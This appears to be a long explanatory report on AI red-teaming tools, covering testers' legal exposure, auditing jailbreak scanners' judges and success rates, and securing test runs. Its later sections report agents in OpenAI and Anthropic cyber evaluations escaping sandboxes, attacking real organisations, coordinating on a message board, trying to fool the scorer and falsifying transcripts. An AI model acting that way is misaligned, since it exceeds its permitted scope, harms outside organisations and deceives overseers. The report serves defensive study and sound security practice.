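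Providers' terms are a more immediate problem. OpenAI forbids users to bypass its protective measures, and Anthropic forbids deliberate jailbreaks for harmful output unless it has approved the work. Running a scanner like garak against their models can break these rules on the first prompt. Providers usually respond by closing the account. They could also sue for breach of contract, but would have trouble proving that a few hundred refused requests caused much financial loss.

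In many countries, a tester who gets a model to produce sexual images of children commits a crime by making or possessing the images, even if the tester has good intentions and hacking law allows the test. The tester needs separate legal permission for such work, and a promise from the model's developer is not enough.

### Safe harbours and the fear of shielding criminals

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily offer two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical one would protect their accounts from closure. Legal protection alone isn't enough, because researchers can't finish a study if they lose access to the model. *A Safe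 Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implicit threat of a ban already discourages safety research.

Longpre and colleagues insist above all that a company should not be the sole judge of whether research was done in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their own definitions. Otherwise, a company could declare embarrassing research to be in bad faith after seeing the results.

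Critics worry that such protection would also shield criminals. The British government has this fear about a broad legal defence, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. But the protection depends on what a person does. A fraudster who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it on victims meets none of the conditions, because he has reported nothing and has caused harm. The British security industry adds that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. That isn't strong evidence, because the countries' laws differ so much, and German researchers would be surprised to see their country's rules described as less restrictive.

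The reply is convincing for legal protection, since a court can examine a person's conduct afterwards, but less so for account protection. A provider that sees an account requesting instructions for a nerve agent has to decide immediately, before anyone has reported or published anything, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher as easily as a student can. An outside body, such as a university, could vouch for researchers in advance, which would protect the provider but, like other gated access, exclude independent testers without the right contacts.

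Britain's planned reform would give researchers only narrow protection. The Record reported in May 2026 that the proposed defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, and the proposal didn't address tests run by an AI agent. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce, held it. The Home Office said it was still refining the plan. The similarly named *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) received Royal Assent on 8 July, but the Home Office (2026) describes it as a power to designate bodies linked to foreign states.

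Companies have gone somewhat further than legislators in protecting testers, but not very far. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major model developer that offered outside testers comprehensive protection. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour that month, but it covers research into security flaws in general, not AI specifically. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, launched a standard text that organisations can use to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, it complements a 2022 text that many organisations had adopted for ordinary software.

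CyberScoop notes that HackerOne's text is meant to cover AI safety and other unintended behaviour, which gives it an advantage over the Justice Department's policy. But it helps a researcher only if the organisation she wants to test has adopted it. The OpenAI and Anthropic bounties also protect participants, within the limits of each programme. A tester should save a dated copy of the policy she relies on, since the company can change it during her study.

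### A German maker, an American host and a British user

Suppose a researcher in Berlin publishes a scanner on GitHub that contains 100 jailbreaks and a judge. Its description says it is for testing models with permission. A man in Leeds downloads it and uses his own paid account to run it against a chatbot on an American company's servers, without asking the company.

The researcher faces little risk of conviction in Germany. The scanner's design and description indicate that it is meant for testing, so its purpose isn't criminal under the 2009 ruling. It is also doubtful that a jailbreak leads to one of the offences section 202c covers. She can rely on the exemption from export controls because she published openly. British prosecutors would have to establish jurisdiction over her and then prove that she believed criminal use was likely. American hacking law has no general offence of publishing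 such a tool, although someone who deliberately helps a particular attacker can be guilty of that attacker's crime.

GitHub's rules allow the scanner, and GitHub would have little reason to fear liability for hosting it. If the company whose chatbot failed the test complained, GitHub could leave the scanner online.

The man in Leeds has the most to lose. He has probably broken his provider's terms, so the provider may close his account, and he could lose any other work that depends on it. Criminal charges seem unlikely in the United States after *Van Buren*. They are harder to rule out in Britain, where the Computer Misuse Act punishes unauthorised access to any program or data and there is no statutory defence for research. A prosecutor would still have to show that an account holder who asks forbidden questions has gained unauthorised access, and that a trial would be in the public interest.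 The government's planned defence would not help him, since he wasn't scanning an internet-facing system for known flaws and almost certainly lacks the required accreditation.

Suppose the scanner also contains a prompt injection that makes the chatbot reveal other customers' conversations, and he runs it. He may have committed an offence in both countries, even if he reports the flaw the same day. The American policy on good-faith research might spare him a federal charge, but in Britain he would depend on the prosecutor's discretion. The researcher's risk also rises, though much less than his, because a working attack on a named product looks more like a tool for illegal access than a list of jailbreaks does. Her best evidence of an honest purpose would be that she reported the flaw and waited for the repair before publishing.

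If the American company had adopted HackerOne's text before the test, the first version of the case would probably have ended with the tester reporting what he found and the company thanking him. The outcome of the second version would depend on whether he stopped as soon as he saw somebody else's data.

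## Auditing whether the tool measures what it claims

A tester who is legally allowed to run a tool still needs to know whether its results are accurate. A scanner's reported attack success rate, say 20%, depends on the attacks, the target, the number of attempts and the judge used to score the answers. An auditor checks all of these and estimates how far the reported rate may be from the true one.

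### Fixing the version and the settings

The auditor first records everything that could change the result, including the versions of the tool and the target, the number of attempts per request, the judge model, and the judge score at which an answer counts as a success. The auditor also records the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts matters when comparing jailbreak methods. The researchers ran eight published methods against three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests. On the model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a science-fiction template called DeepInception by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting method was allowed up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception was allowed only one. When both were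 allowed up to five, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

### Checking what the probes cover

A long list of probe categories doesn't guarantee broad coverage. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories in garak, most with only one to five probes. The four probes in one category differ only in the grammatical tense of the request.

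The auditor should read a sample of the prompts and ask whether a model that obeyed them would do anything wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. One was a harmless question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category and treated it as a failure of the models' safeguards.

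The number of prompts in each category also affects the overall score. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak against the model Command R. About 72% of the prompts belonged to a single category, which exploits a model's social biases and had the lowest success rate. Pooling all the prompts gives an overall rate of about 37%, while averaging the four categories gives about 55%. Either is defensible if the report states which one it uses. The auditor should also add unpublished attacks, since developers may have trained their models on the public ones.

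### Having people label the answers

To find the judge's errors, the auditor needs human labels for a sample of answers. At least two people should label each answer using a written definition of success, without seeing the judge's verdict. Definitions vary a lot. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. One of the judges that Nguyen and colleagues used also scored how specific and convincing an answer was, so it could score such an answer as a failed attack.

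Suppose the judge has counted 160 of 800 attempts as successes. The auditor picks half of these at random, and people find that 45 of the 80 are real. She also has people label half of the 640 attempts that the judge counted as failures, and they find 5 real successes among the 320. Doubling these numbers gives the following estimates for the whole run:

| | Judge counts a success | Judge counts a failure |
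|---|---|---|
| Real success | 90 | 10 |
| Real failure | 70 | 630 |

The judge correctly labeled 90% of the real successes and 90% of the real failures, but 70 of the 160 successes it reported, or 44%, were actually failures.

An auditor who labelled only the reported successes would never find the 10 that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has this limitation because its 6,642 human labels cover only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Most attacks fail, so labelling the failures too would have used up the budget. On average, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on balanced samples of the flagged answers. This result is a serious warning, but it probably overstates how often the judges err on ordinary output, since the sample left out every answer the first judge found harmless.

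### Measuring the judge's errors

The simplest judges search for words, and they can be badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A judge that looks for refusal phrases scored the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, but a language model with detailed scoring instructions did so in only 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected answers merely translated the request back into English, and the phrase-matching judge counted them as successes because they contained no refusal. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a judge that counted refusals as successful jailbreaks because they quoted the harmful phrase.

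Judges that are themselves models also make mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the verdicts of several such judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three general-purpose models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Adding a one-sentence refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer flipped their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

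### Correcting the success rate

Once the auditor knows the judge's error rates, she can correct other runs without labelling every answer. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the observed rate consists of real successes that the judge catches and failures that it wrongly counts:

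observed rate = caught × true rate + (1 − cleared) × (1 − true rate)

Here "caught" is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and "cleared" is the share of real failures that it clears. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + cleared − 1) ÷ (caught + cleared − 1)

If the observed success rate is 20% and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures, the true rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5%. This matches the table, where 100 of the 800 attempts really succeeded.

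Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend the simpler correction of multiplying the observed rate by the share of reported successes that are real. In the example, this gives 20% × 90/160 = 11.25%. This is slightly too low because the method removes false successes but doesn't add missed ones. With a judge that misses most harmful answers, like some that Gao tested, the method would make the target look much safer than it is.

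The full correction fails if the judge is poor. When "caught" and "cleared" add up to barely more than 1, the judge does little better than chance, and the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies every small error. The formula can also give a negative rate, which means the error rates assumed for the judge don't fit the run.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

A correction that works for one target model may not work for another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

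In a numerical example from the same paper, two models each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured attack success rate is 46% on average for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 76% of the successful attacks against the first model and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. For the second model, those rates are 90% and 30%.

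If the first model is actually somewhat less safe, the same judge puts the two in the wrong order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 55% | 45% |
| Rate the judge reports | 49% | 57% |
| Corrected with the average error rates for both models | 43% | 57% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 55% | 45% |

Using average error rates makes the ranking worse by widening the false gap from 8 points to 13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data. A correction that used one set of error rates for two models put the weaker one ahead on biology exam questions, with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Labelling a separate sample for each target takes more work, but a ranking isn't trustworthy without it.

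### Repeating the runs

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so the auditor needs several for each prompt. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), a study of reasoning models that used garak, collected three. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail all three times in about 73% of cases (0.9³).

More attempts also make an attack look stronger if the tool counts a request as broken after a single success. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival method, GCG. Its own method could draw 392 answers per request, compared with one for GCG. A request that the model grants 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

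Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. First, both must estimate the same kind of quantity, such as the chance of success in one attempt against similar requests. Second, the prompts and the judge must measure that quantity accurately in both cases. Using the same judge for both isn't enough, as the example of models A and B shows.

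The researchers also suggest sending the unmodified requests as often as the jailbroken ones, as a baseline. When they sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, Llama 2 gave at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

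Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model always refuses a request, and the judge wrongly counts 10% of refusals as successes, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if errors are independent). The auditor therefore has to measure the judge's errors on the final result for each request as well as on single answers.

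### Reporting the uncertainty

In the example with 800 attempts, the usual 95% interval around the observed 20% runs from about 17% to 23%. It excludes the true rate of 12.5% because it accounts for chance but not for the judge's errors.

If the auditor estimated those errors from a separate set of 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the interval around the corrected rate would run from roughly 5% to 20%. This interval is much wider, but it reflects the uncertainty more accurately. Labelling 400 failures instead of 100 would narrow it to about 8% to 17%. Labelling more successes would help far less, because most attempts are failures and small changes in the false-alarm rate therefore matter more.

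These intervals treat the attempts as independent, but ten answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so they contain less information than answers to ten different prompts. An auditor can allow for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of prompts, keeping all the answers to each one, and recalculating the rate each time.

### What comparisons of scanners have found

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu published an early comparison of four open-source scanners in 2024. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four models and labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand. The margin of error in the table is their estimate of how much a judge's mistakes could distort the success rate.

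| Tool | How it judged answers in 2024 | Prompts | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly by matching text | 3,947 | 26.4% |
| PyRIT | With a language model | 330 | 22.7% |
| CyberSecEval (Meta) | With rules for insecure code and other patterns | 1,008 | 19.8% |
| Giskard | With a mix of text matching and language models | 190 | 15.6% |

Garak's largest margin corresponded to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Some mistakes had trivial causes. In one test, garak's judge searched the answer for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a success because the model had left out the colon. PyRIT's judges were the most reliable overall, though its multi-turn test had only 20 prompts. Some of the smallest margins are hard to interpret. One is 0.12% for a set of 41 prompts, where a single wrong verdict would amount to 2.4%.

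The table is now mainly of historical interest because Brokman and colleagues tested garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, and both tools have changed greatly since then. Newer comparisons often list features instead of error rates. *OpenRT* (2026), for example, compares PyRIT and DeepTeam with a rival framework that its own authors built.

Recent evidence is better for scanners of agent skills, packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent new abilities. These scanners look for malicious packages rather than attack a model, but many also use a language model as judge. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six of them on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones when running on the model Qwen3.6. On GPT-5.4 it missed slightly fewer but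 wrongly flagged 30.8%. A rule-based scanner from the skill marketplace ClawHub raised no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) likewise found that ready-made scanners reduced false alarms only by missing far more malicious skills.

Yang, Ying and colleagues also read the scanners' reports to find out why the scanners failed. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had 412 misses across three models. In 324 of them, it detected the suspicious content but then dismissed it. This finding is more useful to a maintainer than an error rate because it points to the review step as the part to repair.

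### How many of AI-Infra-Guard's alerts are real

AI-Infra-Guard's developers have published error rates for its skill scanner. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results with nine different judge models. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless skills that the scanner flags, ranged from 1.20% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.67% with GPT 5.5.

Suppose a company scans 1,000 skills, of which 10 are malicious, and the scanner catches 9 of these. At the lower false-positive rate, it also flags about 12 of the 990 harmless skills, so about 43% of its alerts are real. At the higher rate, it flags about 185 harmless skills, so someone would have to read about 194 reports, under 5% of them real, to find the 9 malicious skills.

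Such a rate is the share of harmless skills that are wrongly flagged, but journalists and buyers can easily mistake it for the share of flags that are false. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* took the higher rate to mean that close to one flag in five is false. In Tencent's test, where about 70% of the skills were malicious or suspicious, only about one flag in 13 was false. In the company's case, about 19 in 20 flags would be false.

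The lower figure also rests on very few cases. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, the public scores come from a test set with only 166 harmless skills, so a rate of 1.20% means two false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.3%, in which case only about 17% of the company's alerts would be real. The leaderboard also lists DeepSeek v4 Flash with exactly the four scores that the technical report gives for Claude Opus 4.6, so one of the two is probably mislabelled.

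Independent results were worse. Yang, Ying and colleagues found that AI-Infra-Guard flagged 7.3% to 13.6% of harmless skills and missed 12.5% to 20.2% of malicious ones, depending on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, which both teams used, Tencent reported that the scanner missed about 4% of risky skills, while the independent team found that it missed about 20% of malicious ones. This doesn't prove Tencent's figures wrong, because the teams tested different skills, and Tencent counted suspicious skills as risky while the independent team excluded them. The independent team also had to choose its own threshold for blocking a skill, because the tool gives only a score.

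Malicious skills may also be rarer than in the company's example. An earlier study confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones (0.16%). If that is the true share, only about one alert in nine would be real, even at the 1.20% false-positive rate. Yang, Ying and colleagues rechecked the 157 and agreed that 95 were malicious. An auditor should therefore check the labels in a test set before using it to grade a tool.

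### Who checks the tools

The best-known standards don't certify that a red-team tool measures correctly. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations evaluate how well their testing methods work, but NIST doesn't approve tools under it. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, auditors can certify how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those auditors. A company could hold this certificate and still use a scanner with a poor judge. OWASP publishes testing guidance but doesn't endorse products.

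Legislators have paid more attention to auditors than to the tools they use. California's AB 1405, as introduced in February 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by auditors. That could help exclude dishonest auditors, but an honest one could still rely on an inaccurate tool.

For now, tool makers often evaluate their own tools. Tencent's laboratory helped create both the AI-Infra-Guard scanner and the benchmark the laboratory uses to score it. The laboratory has published the benchmark, so others can check the results, but it could also tune the scanner to the test cases.

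Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set a minimum accuracy for judges. A scanner whose judge fell below the minimum for one kind of attack would not qualify for testing that kind, even if it had suitable probes. This sensibly avoids giving a whole tool one grade, but the regulator would need labelled answers that tool makers had not seen, and would have to approve each combination of tool and judge model separately. On one set of real-world skills, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a certificate for the first combination would not help someone who used the second.

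## Securing the tool and containing its test runs

An accurate scanner can still endanger the company that runs it. The scanner needs a key for every model it tests, and anyone who steals a key can use the model at the company's expense. It also reads text from strangers, some of it hostile, and it may run code. Security staff tend to trust the scanner, and they may overlook odd behaviour because it is supposed to send attacks.

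Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scanner has no login. Its developers told Help Net Security that it is "a single-operator tool by design", and the project's pages warn users not to put it on the internet. The developers advise users to add firewall rules and place the scanner behind a reverse proxy, a separate program that asks for a password or admits only certain addresses. Without these protections, anyone who can reach the scanner over the network can use it and the model keys it holds.

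This design is reasonable for one person with a laptop but risky for a team, because the tool still works if somebody forgets the proxy. A safer default for such tools is to accept connections only from the same machine until the operator sets a password.

A login wouldn't stop attacks that arrive in the material being scanned. When AI-Infra-Guard checks an agent skill, a language model reads files that an attacker may have written, and these can contain a prompt injection telling the model to call the skill harmless. Since version 4.1.9, the tool has put such text in a marked block and told the model to treat it as data. The developers say this greatly reduces simple and moderately clever injections, but they call it "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". If the scanning model can only return a verdict, a successful injection makes that verdict wrong, but if the model can also run commands,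 the injection might get it to send the keys to the attacker.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers used Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, to attack its users. Companies often run Trivy as they might run a red-team tool, automatically and with access to their passwords and keys. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers exploited a mistake in the project's automated build system in late February and stole a powerful access token. Trivy's team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) adds that the team didn't cancel all the old credentials at once, so the attackers may have used one that still worked to read the new ones.

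On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service, so even a company whose settings specified a version from years earlier received the attackers' code. That code collected passwords and keys, sent them out, and then ran the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. Trivy's team contained the attack after about three hours, although the redirected component remained dangerous until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions.

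The developers of LiteLLM, open-source software that connects programs to many companies' AI models, used Trivy to check their own code. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they say they believe the break-in began with Trivy, and that the attackers reportedly used stolen credentials to get into LiteLLM's publishing system. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. These versions searched users' computers for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

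FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, published a warning the same day. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but tells anyone who installed or upgraded the software during a period of more than five hours to check their systems. Users should use the longer period, since an unnecessary check takes little effort.

Some victims may never have heard of Trivy or LiteLLM. LiteLLM's developers warn that programs that depend on the package could have installed the malicious versions automatically. Suppose a bank installed a red-team tool that used LiteLLM to reach its target models. If the tool accepted the newest version of LiteLLM, that version could have stolen the bank's keys even though the tool's maintainer had done nothing malicious and the tool's own code hadn't changed.

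### Tests that reached real systems

A tool that only exchanges text with a chatbot is unlikely to break into servers. The danger is greater when the target is an agent that can run code, and greatest when the test asks that agent to hack something. In July 2026, agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

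OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

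The test set-up contributed to the failure. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet, but they shared a server for installing software packages, through which they could communicate with each other and reach the internet indirectly. Many of the agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it.

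OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. In late May, one internal team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the evaluation, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken control of the package server. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it, and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders handling the incident didn't know what the message board meant. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July.

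A better set-up might have prevented the breach, but the agents' behaviour was also at fault. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. They also exploited previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI could not have patched in advance.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. A misunderstanding between the two companies left Claude with internet access, although its instructions stated that it had none. The first incident dates from April, and nobody noticed until July.

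The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for its target. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Its scanner ran the package's hidden code, and Claude used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. A scanner that runs suspicious code should therefore do so on a machine without credentials.

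Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to behave as intended. That fairly describes the open internet connection, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that its target was real and kept attacking. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

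Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that its environments had internet access by mistake. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to EDRM (2026), Meta also attributed its case to a misconfiguration by its evaluator. The OpenAI case is presumably separate from the Hugging Face breach, which happened in OpenAI's own environment. When several developers use the same evaluator, a mistake in its set-up can affect all of them.

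Both developers have since changed their procedures. OpenAI removed the package server from the test environment, cut network access, and now runs risky code in virtual machines, which isolate it better from the host computer. It also expanded the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning. When an alert is serious enough to page staff, they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside evaluators.

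It is too early to say how well these changes work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different one. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the repairs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

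### What to require before release

A maintainer should start by signing each release, so that users can check that it came from the holder of her signing key. Signing would have exposed the false LiteLLM packages to anyone who checked, unless the attackers had also stolen the key. LiteLLM's developers now sign their Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. Signing might not have helped with Trivy, because the attackers used the project's own release system, which would have signed the malicious version if it signed releases automatically. A person should therefore approve each release with a key that the automated system doesn't hold.

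The maintainer should also pin the tool's dependencies by naming the exact version of every package it uses. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the attack because the image pins its dependencies. But a version number alone would not have protected users of Trivy's GitHub component, because the attackers had redirected the version labels. Aqua Security recommends pinning to a commit hash, a code calculated from the files' content that changes if anyone alters them.

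Pinned packages need regular updates, or old flaws remain unfixed. Aqua Security's commercial products avoided the malicious Trivy version because Aqua adds new open-source versions to them only after a delay and a security review. A one-week wait before updating would likewise have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions. However, it would delay urgent fixes, and CrowdStrike found that attackers often strike within two days of the release of exploit code. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates and review urgent ones immediately.

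Keys should allow only what the test requires. If a tester gives the scanner the same key that her company's customer chatbot uses, a thief could run up a large bill, and the company could not cancel the key without taking the chatbot offline. Attackers have already stolen model keys to run ARTEX. A separate key with a spending limit of $100 would cap the company's loss and be easy to cancel. Likewise, a security scanner in the maintainer's own build system should not be able to read the credentials for publishing releases.

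The tool should also block network access by default. The part that sends prompts needs a connection to the target model, but the sandbox, the closed environment where an agent's code runs, often needs none. Before each run, the tool can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if it connects. This check could have caught the open connection in Irregular's environments. It would probably have missed the problem at OpenAI, where the route out went through another server, so an auditor also has to test every service the sandbox can reach.

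The tool should enforce a declared list of permitted targets for each run and include that list in the agent's instructions. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But instructions alone are a weak safeguard. In two runs, Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that a real company must be part of the exercise. The list should contain exact network addresses, since a fictional company's name may match a real one's. For fictional companies, test designers can use web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

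Logs let investigators find out what happened, sometimes months later. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and without the old transcripts they might never have learned of them. The target must not be able to change the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records, but either way the tool should record network traffic from outside the sandbox, so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's transcript. It should also restrict access to the logs, because they show which attacks worked.

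A stop control has to end all runs at once and cancel their keys. It also needs a rule about when to use it, because OpenAI's responders could have stopped the evaluation in June but didn't think it necessary. A safer rule is to end the test unless somebody has a documented reason to continue. Staff may then have to clean up what the agents left behind. OpenAI's responders, for example, removed 22 administrator accounts that the company's models had created.

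### Which safeguards an attacker can remove

Anyone with the source code can delete the network block, the target list, the logging and the stop control, probably in an afternoon. An AI model could remove them for someone who can't program. Making these safeguards harder to find would not help much and would make the code harder for honest users to check.

An attacker can also strip the signature and change the pinned packages, but he can't sign the altered tool with the maintainer's key. The signature therefore helps users avoid altered copies when they want the original, which matters for a tool like ARTEX, with more than 130 variants. The signature doesn't stop a criminal who wants an altered copy.

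Limits outside the code are harder to remove. Someone who edits the scanner can delete its own network block, but a company's firewall will still block it, and a spending limit enforced by the model provider will still apply. But these limits apply only to people using that account or network, and a criminal can choose others. A maintainer who runs the tool as a hosted service keeps control of all the safeguards, as long as customers never receive the code.

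The maintainer of an open tool should ignore safeguards that attackers can delete when she estimates how much its release would help them. She can count those safeguards when estimating how likely honest users are to cause an accident.

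## Ownership, maintenance and response to misuse after release

People who adopt a red-team tool depend on its maintainer for years to add new attacks, repair the judge and keep malicious code out. Two of the main model-testing tools changed hands in 2026. OpenAI agreed in March to buy the company behind Promptfoo, and in May Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops software for evaluating AI.

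### What moved in the two transfers

| | Promptfoo | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| New owner | OpenAI, whose models the tool tests | Meridian Labs, which sells no models |
| Code | Same public repository, still under MIT | New repository run by Meridian, still under MIT |
| Name | Came with the company | Meridian publishes the tool as Inspect Petri |
| Staff | The team joined OpenAI | Anthropic announced no transfer of staff |
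| Roadmap | OpenAI decides | Meridian decides |
| Main promise | Open source, with support for many providers' models | Independence from any AI laboratory |

OpenAI wanted Promptfoo's technology for Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents. It said work on the open-source project would continue alongside the new features for Frontier. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". They had 23 staff and said more than 350,000 developers had used the tool. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that the companies did not disclose the price of the acquisition.

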